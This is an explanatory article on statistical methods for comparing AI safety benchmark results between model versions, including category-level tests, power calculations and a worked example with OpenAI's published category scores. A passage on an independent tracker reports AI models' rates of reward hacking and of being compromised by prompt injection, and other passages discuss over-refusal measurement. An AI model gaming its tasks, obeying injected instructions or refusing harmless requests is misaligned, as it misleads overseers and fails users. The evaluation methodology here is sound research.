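The geometric mean ranks A and B differently depending on whether the evaluator counts failures or passes. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 3.3% for A and 4.7% for B, so A is better. The geometric mean of the pass rates is 94.94% for A and 94.99% for B, so B is slightly better. An ordinary average can't reverse the ranking this way, because the average pass rate is always 100% minus the average failure rate. A geometric mean of failure rates responds to ratios, so A's 0.5% on weapons improves its score a great deal. If A had no weapons failures, its geometric mean would be zero, a perfect score, regardless of its failures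 in other categories.

The result is less erratic with pass rates, but high scores can still easily offset a low one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), xAI's Grok-4 scored only 0.40 on HarmBench but averaged 0.84 across HELM Safety's five benchmarks, because it scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four. The geometric mean of its five scores would be only slightly lower, at 0.80.

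The same figures show that equally weighted benchmarks can have very unequal effects on the gaps between models' mean scores. GPT-5 had the highest mean, 0.98, and about four fifths of its lead over Grok-4 came from HarmBench. All six models scored 0.92 or more on the other four benchmarks, so those tests did little to separate them.

### Refusals and capability in the same score

XSTest, one of HELM Safety's five parts, partly measures whether a model is too cautious. Its 450 prompts include harmless ones that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. Kaiyom and colleagues count a refusal of such a question as an error. Without this check, a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe.

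Including an over-refusal score in the same mean gives changes another way to cancel. If a new version gains 0.05 on HarmBench by refusing more and loses 0.05 on XSTest for the same reason, its mean stays the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes this trade-off during training. In one stage, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to its starting level, while its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage partly reversed both changes.

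Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on threats to national security and public safety, scores risk and needless refusals separately. It pairs each of more than 1,000 hostile prompts with a harmless counterpart. The leaderboard ranks models by risk score and shows the refusal score beside it, so a reader can tell a safer model from one that is only more reluctant to answer.

Emmerson and colleagues let users add capability to the score, on the view that a more capable model can do more damage. If s is the safety score and c is a measure of general capability, both out of 100, the dashboard computes a weighted geometric mean:

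score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses w, from 0, which counts only safety, to 1, which counts only lack of capability. Suppose an update leaves s at 80 but raises c from 40 to 60. At w = 0.5, the score falls from 69 to 57. That may be a fair estimate of risk, but a reader who took it as a measure of behaviour would wrongly conclude that the model had become less willing to refuse.

### Limits joined by "and"

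Category limits, such as the 8% limit that B meets and A does not, also give a company a yes-or-no answer, and the company can set them before testing. If the company instead allows 10% on sexual content, hate and fraud but only 3% on self-harm and 1% on weapons, A passes and B fails. Someone still has to justify the limits, as with weights, but a separate maximum for each harm may be easier to debate than how much one harm should count relative to another.

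With a failure limit for each category, a small difference can decide the outcome. If the limit is 8%, a version that fails on 8.5% of prompts in one category is rejected, even if it is much better than its rival in the other four. More categories also mean more chances of exceeding the limit through bad luck. A version with a true failure rate of 5% in every category, tested on 200 prompts per category, would exceed the limit in at least one category about 11% of the time with five categories and 25% of the time with twelve.

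Developers sometimes use the same logic in training. For one set of instruction-following tasks, which averaged about 22 requirements each, Reflection rewarded the model only when an answer met every requirement. This produced more answers that met all the requirements than rewarding the average number met.

Limits and weights can work together. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, evaluate the advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. A proposed action must first pass five checks:

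- The record of the action is complete and valid.
- The evidence behind it is sound.
- The model has understood the hazard.
- Plant procedure and the model's own authority permit the action.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

An action that fails any check gets no score at all, so it can't earn back its place in the ranking by being useful. The others get a weighted sum of subscores from 0 to 1:

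0.15 × evidence + 0.15 × hazard understanding + 0.20 × permissibility + 0.30 × consequences + 0.20 × usefulness

Misra and colleagues don't claim that these weights are universal, and they ask evaluators to test how other plausible weights would change a comparison. They treat the total as secondary and argue for publishing the result of every check beside it. They point out that two systems can have equal totals even when one states its confidence badly if evidence is poor and the other often picks a less useful action. So far the benchmark covers only two plant settings, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, both written within the same project.

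ADMITBench tests one action at a time, so evaluating a whole model means totalling the results, which can hide why the actions failed. Two models may each have 10 inadmissible actions out of 100, one because it exceeds its authority and the other because it relies on faulty sensors. Misra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many actions fail at each check.

### Publishing the list beside the number

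A company can commit to a decision rule before testing and still publish all its category rates afterwards. The commitment stops it from picking a favourable category, and buyers with other priorities can apply a different rule to the published rates. AILuminate comes close to this. It has a grade for each hazard and an overall grade, in which a failure on a defamation prompt counts as much as one on a self-harm prompt.

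Readers need the detail partly because they tend to understand a score better than its limits. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and rate their own understanding of the score. Twenty were confident they knew what the score represented, but only ten were confident they knew what it did not represent.

Seeing the score for every category can change which model someone chooses, even when the mean and the lowest category score both favour the same one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives results in four broad categories, where higher is safer. GPT-5 beats Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the mean, 0.93 to 0.90, and on the lowest category score, 0.83 to 0.81. Its lead comes entirely from system and operational risks, where it scores 0.98 against Claude's 0.81. On content safety, GPT-5 trails by 0.83 to 0.88, so a company concerned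 mainly about harmful content would have reason to prefer Claude.

Differences between tests of AI agents can be much larger. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in which the safety company Gray Swan covers 17 benchmarks. On reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%. On prompt injection (attackers hiding instructions in material the model reads), two other Google models did best, and attackers compromised the better one, Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time. A firm whose agent reads email from strangers would look first at prompt injection, while one that leaves an agent to write and test its own code would care more about reward hacking.

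## Statistical methods for comparing two failure distributions

Versions A and B each failed on 50 of 1,000 prompts, but 35 of A's failures were on sexual content or hate, while 25 of B's were on self-harm or weapons. Even an unchanged model would give different counts on a fresh set of prompts. Statistical tests therefore estimate the **p-value**, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

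Tests of failure profiles and tests of category failure rates can disagree. In the earlier example, the new version halved the failure rate in every category, and total failures fell from 80 to 40. A test of the profiles finds no difference because each category's share of failures is unchanged. A joint test of the three category rates, each measured on 200 prompts per version, gives a p-value of about 0.002, and a test of the overall rate gives about 0.0001.

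### Has the mix of failures changed?

The **chi-squared test of homogeneity** compares profiles. A and B together failed 25 times on sexual content. Each version has half of all the failures, so if their profiles were the same, each would have about 12.5 of those 25. The test works out an expected count like this for every category and version, then adds up the discrepancies:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

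Sexual content contributes 9.0 to the sum, hate 1.0, fraud 0, self-harm 6.4 and weapons 7.4, for a total of 23.7. Once the totals are fixed, only four of the five categories can vary freely, so the test has 4 degrees of freedom. If A and B had the same underlying failure distribution, the statistic would average about 4 and exceed 9.5 one time in twenty. It would reach 23.7 or more about once in 11,000 comparisons (p = 0.00009), so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference between A and B.

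The formula is an approximation, and a common rule is to trust it only if every expected count is at least 5. The smallest here is 5.5. If each version had failed only ten times, with counts of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A and 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 for B, the formula would give a p-value of 0.29, but no expected count would be above 2.5. An **exact test** considers every way of dividing the 20 failures between the versions with the same totals, and adds up the probabilities of the divisions that are at least as uneven as the real one. It gives 0.36. When there are too many divisions to list, a **permutation test** shuffles the version labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data are at least as uneven as the real data.

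A profile test uses only the failures, so its sample is far smaller than the number of prompts and shrinks as models get safer. A model with AILuminate's top grade would fail at most 12 times on the 12,000 prompts of the official test, or about once per category. An exact test would still be valid, but it could detect only extreme changes. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own answers, describes the same problem. The study needed about 249 changed results per training method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the kinds of change seen in its pilot, but its 1,163 test problems produced only 233 to 255.

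### How far apart are the profiles?

A distance between the two failure profiles measures the size of a change, which the p-value does not. If two versions had 10,000 failures each, and the share of self-harm rose from 50% to 52%, the p-value would be about 0.005 even though the mix had barely changed.

**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For A and B it is

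(0.30 + 0.10 + 0 + 0.22 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.40

so 40% of A's failures would have to move to other categories to match B's profile. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no category in common.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** measures how much the category of a failure reveals about which version produced it. Let M be the average of the two profiles, a the share of a category in A's profile, b its share in B's and m its share in M:

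JSD = ½ × sum of a log₂(a/m) + ½ × sum of b log₂(b/m)

The sum is 0.201 for A and 0.174 for B, and the divergence is their average, about 0.19 bits. It can range from 0 to 1 bit, where 1 bit would mean that a failure's category always identifies the version it came from. It gives more weight than total variation distance to changes in categories that were close to empty, such as weapons in A.

Some researchers use the older Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares one profile directly with the other instead of with their average. It becomes infinite if a category is empty in the reference profile but not in the other, which easily happens with rare failures. *View From Above* (Chopra, Li and Haimes, 2024) used this measure to study language models dealing cards for blackjack. It reported a shift if the divergence was not zero and two significance tests both gave p-values of 0.05 or less.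 The first condition adds practically nothing, because even samples from identical sources almost never match exactly.

Estimated distances are also too large on average. Random errors make some shares too high and others too low, but the absolute differences are all positive, so the errors add up. Two versions with the same true profile would show an average total variation distance of about 0.16 with 50 failures each, and 0.05 with 500 each. In the ten-failure example the distance is again 0.40, but chance alone would give 0.35 on average, which is why the exact test was not significant. If the true distance were 0.40, the estimated distance would average about 0.44 over repeated tests with 50 failures per version.

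The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same upward bias. It equals the entropy (a measure of how spread out a profile is) of the average profile minus the average entropy of the two separate profiles. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) proves that entropy calculated from counts is too low on average, by an amount roughly proportional to the number of categories divided by the sample size. Each separate profile is based on half as many failures as the average profile, so its entropy is underestimated more, which makes the divergence too large on average. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) derives a similar upward bias for conditional mutual information, a closely related quantity. For A and B, chance alone would produce about 0.03 of the 0.19 bits. Any published distance should include the value expected by chance.

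### Which categories changed?

A chi-squared test can also compare category rates if it includes passes as well as failures in each category. For A and B, the statistic is 24.9 on 5 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.00014, so at least one rate has almost certainly changed. The evaluator has to test the categories one by one to find out which.

**Fisher's exact test** does this for a single category. A and B together failed on 11 of 400 answers to weapons prompts. If the versions were equally likely to fail, the 11 failures would be a random draw from the 400 answers, 200 of which are A's. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 1 to 10, in either direction, would then be 0.011. Fisher's test is somewhat conservative with small counts, and Barnard's and Boschloo's tests often have more power.

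Running five tests makes a false positive more likely than running one. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 23%, and with twelve categories it is 46%. There are three common corrections.

- **Bonferroni** divides the 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the five p-values must be 0.01 or lower.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/5, 0.05/4, 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5%.
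- **Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of false alarms among the changes that a procedure reports. It compares the sorted p-values with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, finds the last one within its limit, and reports that change and all those with smaller p-values.

| | Failures, A and B | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
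|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20 and 5 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Weapons | 1 and 10 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Self-harm | 4 and 15 | 0.0165 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Hate | 15 and 10 | 0.41 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Fraud | 10 and 10 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

With the Bonferroni correction, only the improvement on sexual content is statistically significant, and a tenfold rise in weapons failures is not. With Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg, three changes are significant, although the change in self-harm only narrowly meets Holm's threshold. Holm never finds fewer significant changes than Bonferroni and gives the same protection against false positives, so Bonferroni has little advantage beyond its simplicity.

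Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences count as significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. Without a correction, 19.2% of the simulations produced at least one false positive, against 4.2% with Bonferroni. Among six real models tested on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairwise differences were significant before correction and 3 were afterwards. Controlling the false discovery rate is more practical when there are many tests. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) does this over 408 comparisons, where Bonferroni would have set a significance threshold of about 0.0001 for each test.

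How strictly to correct for multiple comparisons depends on which error is worse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety researchers should correct leniently, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, and that they should report raw and corrected p-values side by side. Lenient correction suits a search for categories that have got worse, but a developer announcing improvements has the opposite incentive and should face the stricter limit.

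### Using the same prompts

Versions A and B answered the same 200 weapons prompts, but Fisher's test treats their answers as unrelated samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that comparisons without shared items are uncommon in AI evaluation. Some prompts are harder than others for any model, and comparing the versions prompt by prompt removes this source of noise.

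**McNemar's test** does so for one category. Let b be the number of prompts on which only A fails and c the number on which only B fails. The statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

with 1 degree of freedom. Prompts on which the versions agree drop out, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference. For small counts there is an exact version, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) describes as a coin-tossing problem. If the versions are equally good, each prompt on which they disagree is equally likely to favour either one.

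The totals for A and B limit how many failures the two can share, but they don't give the exact number. If A's one weapons failure is on a prompt that B also fails, b is 0, c is 9, and the p-value is 0.004, which is the probability that nine coin tosses all land on the same side. If A's failure is on a different prompt, b is 1, c is 10, and the p-value is 0.012.

| | Fisher's test | McNemar, no shared failures | McNemar, as many shared as possible |
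|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.00006 |
| Weapons | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Self-harm | 0.0165 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Hate | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

With the maximum overlap, three changes pass even the Bonferroni limit of 0.01. The evaluator could get this result without running any extra prompts, by keeping the two versions' answers matched by prompt. Readers can't do this matching if the developer publishes only totals.

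The gain comes from a formula for the variance of a difference, which Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, apply to model updates:

Var(B − A) = Var(B) + Var(A) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if the versions tend to fail on the same prompts. Ignoring the pairing treats it as zero. For self-harm, the standard error of the change (the typical size of its chance error) is 2.1 percentage points without pairing and 1.6 with pairing if the two versions' failures overlap as much as possible. An unpaired test would need 1.7 times as many prompts to match that precision. In Mandujano Reyes's real data, pairing reduced the standard error of a difference between two models from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of significant differences stayed at five.

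McNemar's test detects only a net change in the number of failures. If A and B each failed ten fraud prompts, with none in common, b and c would both be 10 and the statistic would be zero.

Two extensions handle outcomes with more than two labels, such as when the grader marks each answer as safe, vague or fully harmful, or categorises the answer's content instead of the prompt. The evaluator makes a table of how many prompts went from each label under A to each label under B.

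The **Bowker test** checks whether movement between every pair of labels is equal in both directions. If n₁₂ prompts went from label 1 to label 2 and n₂₁ went the other way, it adds up (n₁₂ − n₂₁)² / (n₁₂ + n₂₁) over all pairs of labels. The **Stuart-Maxwell test** checks only whether each label is as common under B as under A. Its statistic is

χ² = dᵀ V⁻¹ d

where d lists the change in each label's total, leaving out one label because the changes add up to zero, and V estimates how much those changes vary and move together by chance.

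Suppose an update moves ten prompts from safe to vague, ten from vague to fully harmful and ten from fully harmful to safe. The total for each label stays the same, so the Stuart-Maxwell statistic is 0, but the Bowker statistic is 30 on 3 degrees of freedom, a p-value of about one in a million. Stuart-Maxwell is the right test for comparing the rates, while Bowker is the right test for whether the model now treats prompts differently.

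The two tests give the same result for A and B because each failure has the same category as its prompt. A prompt can therefore only move between "safe" and one type of failure, and both statistics equal the sum of the five McNemar statistics. That sum is 23.7 if the versions share no failures and 40.0 if they share as many as possible.

### How many prompts this takes

The main objection to testing categories is that most tests have too few prompts in each. **Statistical power** is the chance that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the 0.05 level, each version must answer about

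n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts. For a rise from 0.5% to 1%, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 4,670 prompts per version, or 3,679 if the evaluator tests for change in only one direction. With a Bonferroni correction for five categories, the number rises to about 6,950 in each category, or almost 35,000 in total. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends 95% power for studies of dangerous capabilities, which would take about 7,700 prompts per category even without a correction.

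A category with 200 prompts falls far short of this. It gives roughly 80% power to detect the tenfold difference between A and B on weapons, but if the failure rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the expected number of failures only rises from one to two. Fisher's test cannot reach 0.05 with fewer than six failures in total, and if there are exactly six, all must come from the same version. The chance of detecting this doubling is under 1%. When the test does detect it, the estimated rise will be far too large. For example, six failures against none gives an estimated rise of 3 percentage points, six times the real one. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, call this a magnitude error and consider it a more serious danger than the usual false alarm.

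Whole benchmarks have the same weakness. Kaur calculated the power of eight well-known suites to detect a halving of the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for 250 prompts to 59.3% for 2,100, and was 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. These figures depend only on the number of prompts and an assumed failure rate, and they treat each suite as a single category. Testing each HarmBench category separately would reduce the power further. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts to detect a halving.

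The total failure rate is less noisy than the category rates, so it can be used to detect a general change with fewer prompts. If the failure rate doubles from 0.5% to 1% in each of five categories, the total shows the change with 4,670 prompts across all five, or fewer than 1,000 per category.

But the total loses this advantage if only one category gets worse. It then rises from 0.5% to just 0.6%, and detecting that takes about 86,000 prompts per version. Testing the categories separately, with the Bonferroni correction, takes 35,000. If another category improves by the same amount, the total stays the same, so testing it cannot detect the change with any number of prompts. The total is therefore the better test when a change affects all categories alike, but not when it is confined to a few.

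Pairing results by prompt can reduce the number of prompts needed. If the new version fails on every prompt that the old one failed, plus as many others, McNemar's test needs about 1,600 prompts per category to detect the doubling, compared with 4,670 without pairing. If the two versions' failures don't overlap, it needs about 4,700, so the benefit depends on how much they overlap.

Similar prompts further increase the number of prompts needed. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one will tend to fail on the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 200 prompts give about as much information as 105 independent ones. All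 the tests above assume independent prompts, so using them on the 200 prompts without this correction will show too many changes.

When samples are small, some researchers describe the differences between categories without testing them. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that operate computers leak private information, had 117 cases, enough to detect a difference of 11.7 points with 80% power. Its three types of failure had 75, 24 and 18 cases, so the study only describes the differences between them.

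### Pooling rare categories and shrinking noisy ones

An evaluator can also merge rare categories. Self-harm and weapons together had 5 failures in 400 prompts under A and 25 in 400 under B. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.00025, much lower than for either category alone. But merging self-harm with sexual content gives 24 failures under A and 20 under B, which hides the fact that the two categories moved in opposite directions. An aggregate score can hide changes in the same way. As with any scoring rule, the evaluator has to choose the groups before seeing the results.

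A **hierarchical model** pools information without merging the categories. It treats the true changes as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards the average, a process called shrinkage. In its simplest form,

adjusted change = average + k × (observed change − average)

with k = T / (T + V), where T is the variance of the true changes across categories and V is the variance of one category's estimate due to chance. Noisy categories have a large V and move more.

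The observed changes across A and B's five categories have a variance of 28.3. Chance explains about 4.7 of that, leaving 23.6 for T. This puts k between 0.80 and 0.90, so the changes shrink only a little.

| | Sexual content | Hate | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed change, points | −7.5 | −2.5 | 0 | +5.5 | +4.5 |
| Adjusted change, points | −6.0 | −2.0 | 0 | +4.6 | +4.0 |

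Gelman and colleagues argue that hierarchical models usually make corrections for multiple tests unnecessary. In their simulations of eight schools with small true differences, 7% of the ordinary comparisons between schools were significant, and 63% of those had the right sign. With a hierarchical model, only 0.5% were significant, but 89% of those had the right sign.

In *HiBayES*, a software framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend hierarchical models for AI evaluations, particularly those with fewer than 20 results per group. Their model gives each subject area its own success rate and draws those rates, on a log-odds scale, from a shared distribution. Small categories can also add noise to an average over categories. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives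 an example in which noise from one small task hides a real difference between two models, and a hierarchical model reduces that noise.

Shrinkage can hide a rise in failures when only one category gets worse. Weapons failures rose by 4.5 points. If the other four categories had not changed, the variance of the five changes would be no larger than chance predicts, so the simple model would set T to zero and estimate all five changes at around 1 point. It would do so even though Fisher's test gives the weapons rise a p-value of 0.011. Full Bayesian versions allow for uncertainty about T and shrink less, but in the same direction. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) derives the general rule that pooling helps when an estimate is noisy and the true value is near the centre, and hurts when the true value is far from it.

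Pooling can also turn an undecided result into a finding of "no change". *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested for one effect in nine conditions. When the conditions were analysed separately, six showed no meaningful effect and three were undecided. After pooling, all nine were classed as showing no meaningful effect. That is reasonable if the conditions are alike, but failure categories such as weapons and hate speech may not be. It is safest to publish pooled and separate estimates together. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, fitted both pooled and separate models to its five tasks.

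More complex versions of these models, called mixed models, also estimate how difficult each prompt is. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, presents results for 22 AI models on three benchmarks and finds that mixed models often give narrower margins of error but require more assumptions. It also distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on all similar questions. The p-values for A and B concern performance on all similar questions, which is the relevant measure for predicting how a model will respond to untested prompts.

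### Showing that a category has not got worse

A and B failed equally often on fraud (p = 1), but this does not establish that B is as safe as A in that category. The standard error of the change is 2.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real rise of up to 3.6 points from a base of 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A **non-inferiority test** reverses the burden of proof. The company first decides how large a rise it would tolerate, and a category passes only if

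observed rise + 1.645 × standard error ≤ tolerance

With a tolerance of 2 points, B passes on sexual content and hate. It does not pass on self-harm or weapons, where it is worse, or on fraud, where the failure rate did not change but there were too few prompts to pass. Fraud would need about 1,470 prompts for an 80% chance of passing if the true rates are equal. The overall failure rate can be misleading, because B passes on it, with an upper limit of 1.6 points, despite being clearly worse on self-harm and weapons.

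An **equivalence test** applies the same idea in both directions, using two one-sided tests to show that a rate has neither risen nor fallen by more than the tolerance. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends using it instead of claiming "no significant difference".

Zhang and colleagues simulated what happens when a company releases any update for which it finds no significant harm. Their update was slightly worse than the tolerance in one of 32 categories, with 512 examples in each. The company released it in 99.7% of the simulations, compared with 2.6% when it used a non-inferiority test. With one category, the release rate under the first rule was 92.7%. The rate rose with more categories because the correction for multiple tests made harm harder to prove. A non-inferiority test that every category must pass needs no such correction, because a bad update must pass in the category where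 it is bad. However, more categories make it harder for a good update to pass.

Non-inferiority tests still need enough data. In Zhang and colleagues' trial with small programs that recognise handwritten digits, every update failed the test, including some that seemed better on average, because there were only about 36 examples per digit. Pairing the two versions' results on each prompt helps here too. If A and B failed on the same ten of the 200 fraud prompts, no prompt got worse, and the upper limit on the rise in the failure rate drops from 3.6 percentage points to 1.5.

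Luettgau and colleagues suggest instead treating two models as equivalent if the narrower of their uncertainty intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This is risky for safety decisions, because collecting less data on one model widens its interval and makes equivalence easier to declare. A tolerance fixed in advance avoids this.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | What it detects | What it misses |
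|---|---|---|---|
| Test of the total | Failures and prompts overall | A change in the overall rate | Offsetting changes |
| Chi-squared, exact or permutation test of the profile | Failures by category | A change in the mix of failures | A proportional change in every category |
| Total variation distance, Jensen-Shannon divergence | Failures by category, plus the average distance due to chance | The size of a change in the mix | Whether the change is due to chance |
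| Fisher's test with a correction | Failures and prompts by category | Which rates changed | Small changes in rare categories |
| McNemar's test | Both versions' results on each prompt | A net change in one category, often with fewer prompts | Gains and losses that cancel within the category |
| Stuart-Maxwell test | Both versions' labels for each prompt | A change in how common any label is | Movements that leave the totals the same |
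| Bowker test | Both versions' labels for each prompt | Uneven movement between two labels | Equal movement in both directions |
| Hierarchical model | Failures and prompts for several categories | Changes too large to be noise | A lone change among stable categories |
| Non-inferiority or equivalence test | A tolerance fixed in advance and many prompts | That a rate has stayed within the tolerance | Stability in categories with few prompts |

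## Category results published for successive versions

OpenAI runs the same set of hard prompts on several versions of its models and publishes the score in each category. A reader can use these scores to look for real versions that, like A and B, have the same total but different failures.

### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI calls the set its Production Benchmarks. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explained that recent models scored almost perfectly on an older set, so it was no longer useful for measuring small changes in safety. OpenAI built the replacement around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, using conversations that represent difficult examples from real use.

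The score in a category is the share of outputs that do not break OpenAI's policy, so the failure rate is one minus the score. OpenAI tests the model alone, without the filters used in ChatGPT. The tables from July and August 2026 have the same eight categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) limits the gore category to graphic descriptions and places help with committing violence under violent illicit behaviour.

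OpenAI does not combine the eight scores into one. The averages below are unweighted means of the published scores.

### Two updates with the same average

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, in early May 2026 and updated it later that month and again in June. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card dated 6 August, gives scores for both updates on the same benchmark.

| | May update | June update | Change, points | Share of failures, May | Share of failures, June |
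|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.959 | 0.967 | +0.8 | 9% | 7% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.984 | 0.987 | +0.3 | 3% | 3% |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Hate | 1.000 | 0.965 | −3.5 | 0% | 8% |
| Self-harm | 0.875 | 0.937 | +6.2 | 27% | 14% |
| Gore | 0.797 | 0.827 | +3.0 | 44% | 37% |
| Sexual content | 0.989 | 0.970 | −1.9 | 2% | 6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.991 | 0.939 | −5.2 | 2% | 13% |
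| Average | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.0 | | |

The averages differ by less than 0.05 points, but the failure rate on self-harm fell from 12.5% to 6.3% and the rate on sexual content involving minors rose from 0.9% to 6.1%. Four categories gained a total of 10.3 points and three lost a total of 10.6, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

The total variation distance between the two failure profiles is about 0.23. OpenAI does not say how many prompts each category has, so the shares in the table weight all eight equally.

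### How much of the difference could be chance

The missing prompt counts also prevent a direct significance test, but the rounded scores give some clues to what the counts were. Every hate score in the August table is 1.000, 0.982 or 0.965, which matches 0, 1 or 2 failures out of 57. The extremism scores fit 53 prompts in the same way, and the best fit for sexual content involving minors is about 115. These counts are inferences, and multiples of them would also fit, for example if OpenAI collected two answers to each prompt.

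With 115 prompts, the fall from 0.991 to 0.939 means that failures rose from 1 to 7. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Comparing the versions prompt by prompt would give between 0.03 and 0.07, depending on whether June also failed on the prompt that May failed on. Because there are eight categories to test, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.006, which the fall does not meet under either test. If the category had 230 results instead, the counts would be 2 and 14 and the p-value about 0.004, which would meet it. Whether the fall is significant therefore depends on the number of results in the category, which OpenAI has not published.

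The gain on self-harm is better supported. The two models released in August scored 0.934 and 0.932, and a gap that small suggests the category has several hundred prompts. With 300 prompts, the p-value for the gain would be about 0.01. The self-harm score also rose from the May update to the June one on two other tests in the same card, from 0.852 to 0.967 in long simulated conversations and from 0.894 to 0.938 on prompts with images. It fell slightly, from 0.982 to 0.977, on a test of behaviour towards users under 18.

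No other test in the card gives similar support for the fall in the minors category. None measures the same thing, and results on the closest tests, which cover sexual content for under-18 users and erotic images, hardly changed.

The distance of 0.23 is also weaker evidence of a real change than it looks. If every category had 115 prompts, each version would have about 53 failures, and two versions with identical true profiles would still show an average distance of about 0.18 by chance.

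The two updates are therefore a real example of equal averages with unequal category scores. They are weak evidence that the June update was worse at refusing sexual content involving minors. A larger test, with about 190 prompts per version in that category, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.9% to 6.1%.

The tie depends on how the results are averaged. If self-harm has several hundred prompts and sexual content involving minors has 115, an average over prompts would give more weight to the gain on self-harm than to the loss on the other category, and June would probably have the better score.

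### Other steps between versions

The July and August cards together cover eight version changes. Four are in the Thinking series, whose models reason at length before answering, and four are in ChatGPT's faster default models. GPT-5.6 Sol is the last model in both series because OpenAI released one version of it in July and another in August.

| Step | Average before | Average after | Categories up | Categories down |
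|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 to 5.2 Thinking | 0.916 | 0.953 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 to 5.4 Thinking | 0.953 | 0.954 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 Thinking | 0.954 | 0.931 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking to 5.6 Sol (July) | 0.931 | 0.930 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3 to 5.5 Instant | 0.900 | 0.864 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to its May update | 0.864 | 0.942 | 7 | 0 |
| May update to June update | 0.942 | 0.942 | 4 | 3 |
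| June update to GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 0.942 | 0.922 | 2 | 6 |

The average changed by less than 0.2 points in three of the eight steps, so near-ties are evidently not rare, at least at this company. The distances between the failure profiles in those steps were 0.17, 0.20 and 0.23.

No category fell in the two steps with the largest gains in the average. A reader who saw only the average rise from 0.864 to 0.942 with the May update would have guessed correctly that no category had become less safe. In the other six steps, some categories rose and others fell. That alone does not prove that real gains offset real losses, because some categories would also rise and others fall between two runs of an unchanged model.

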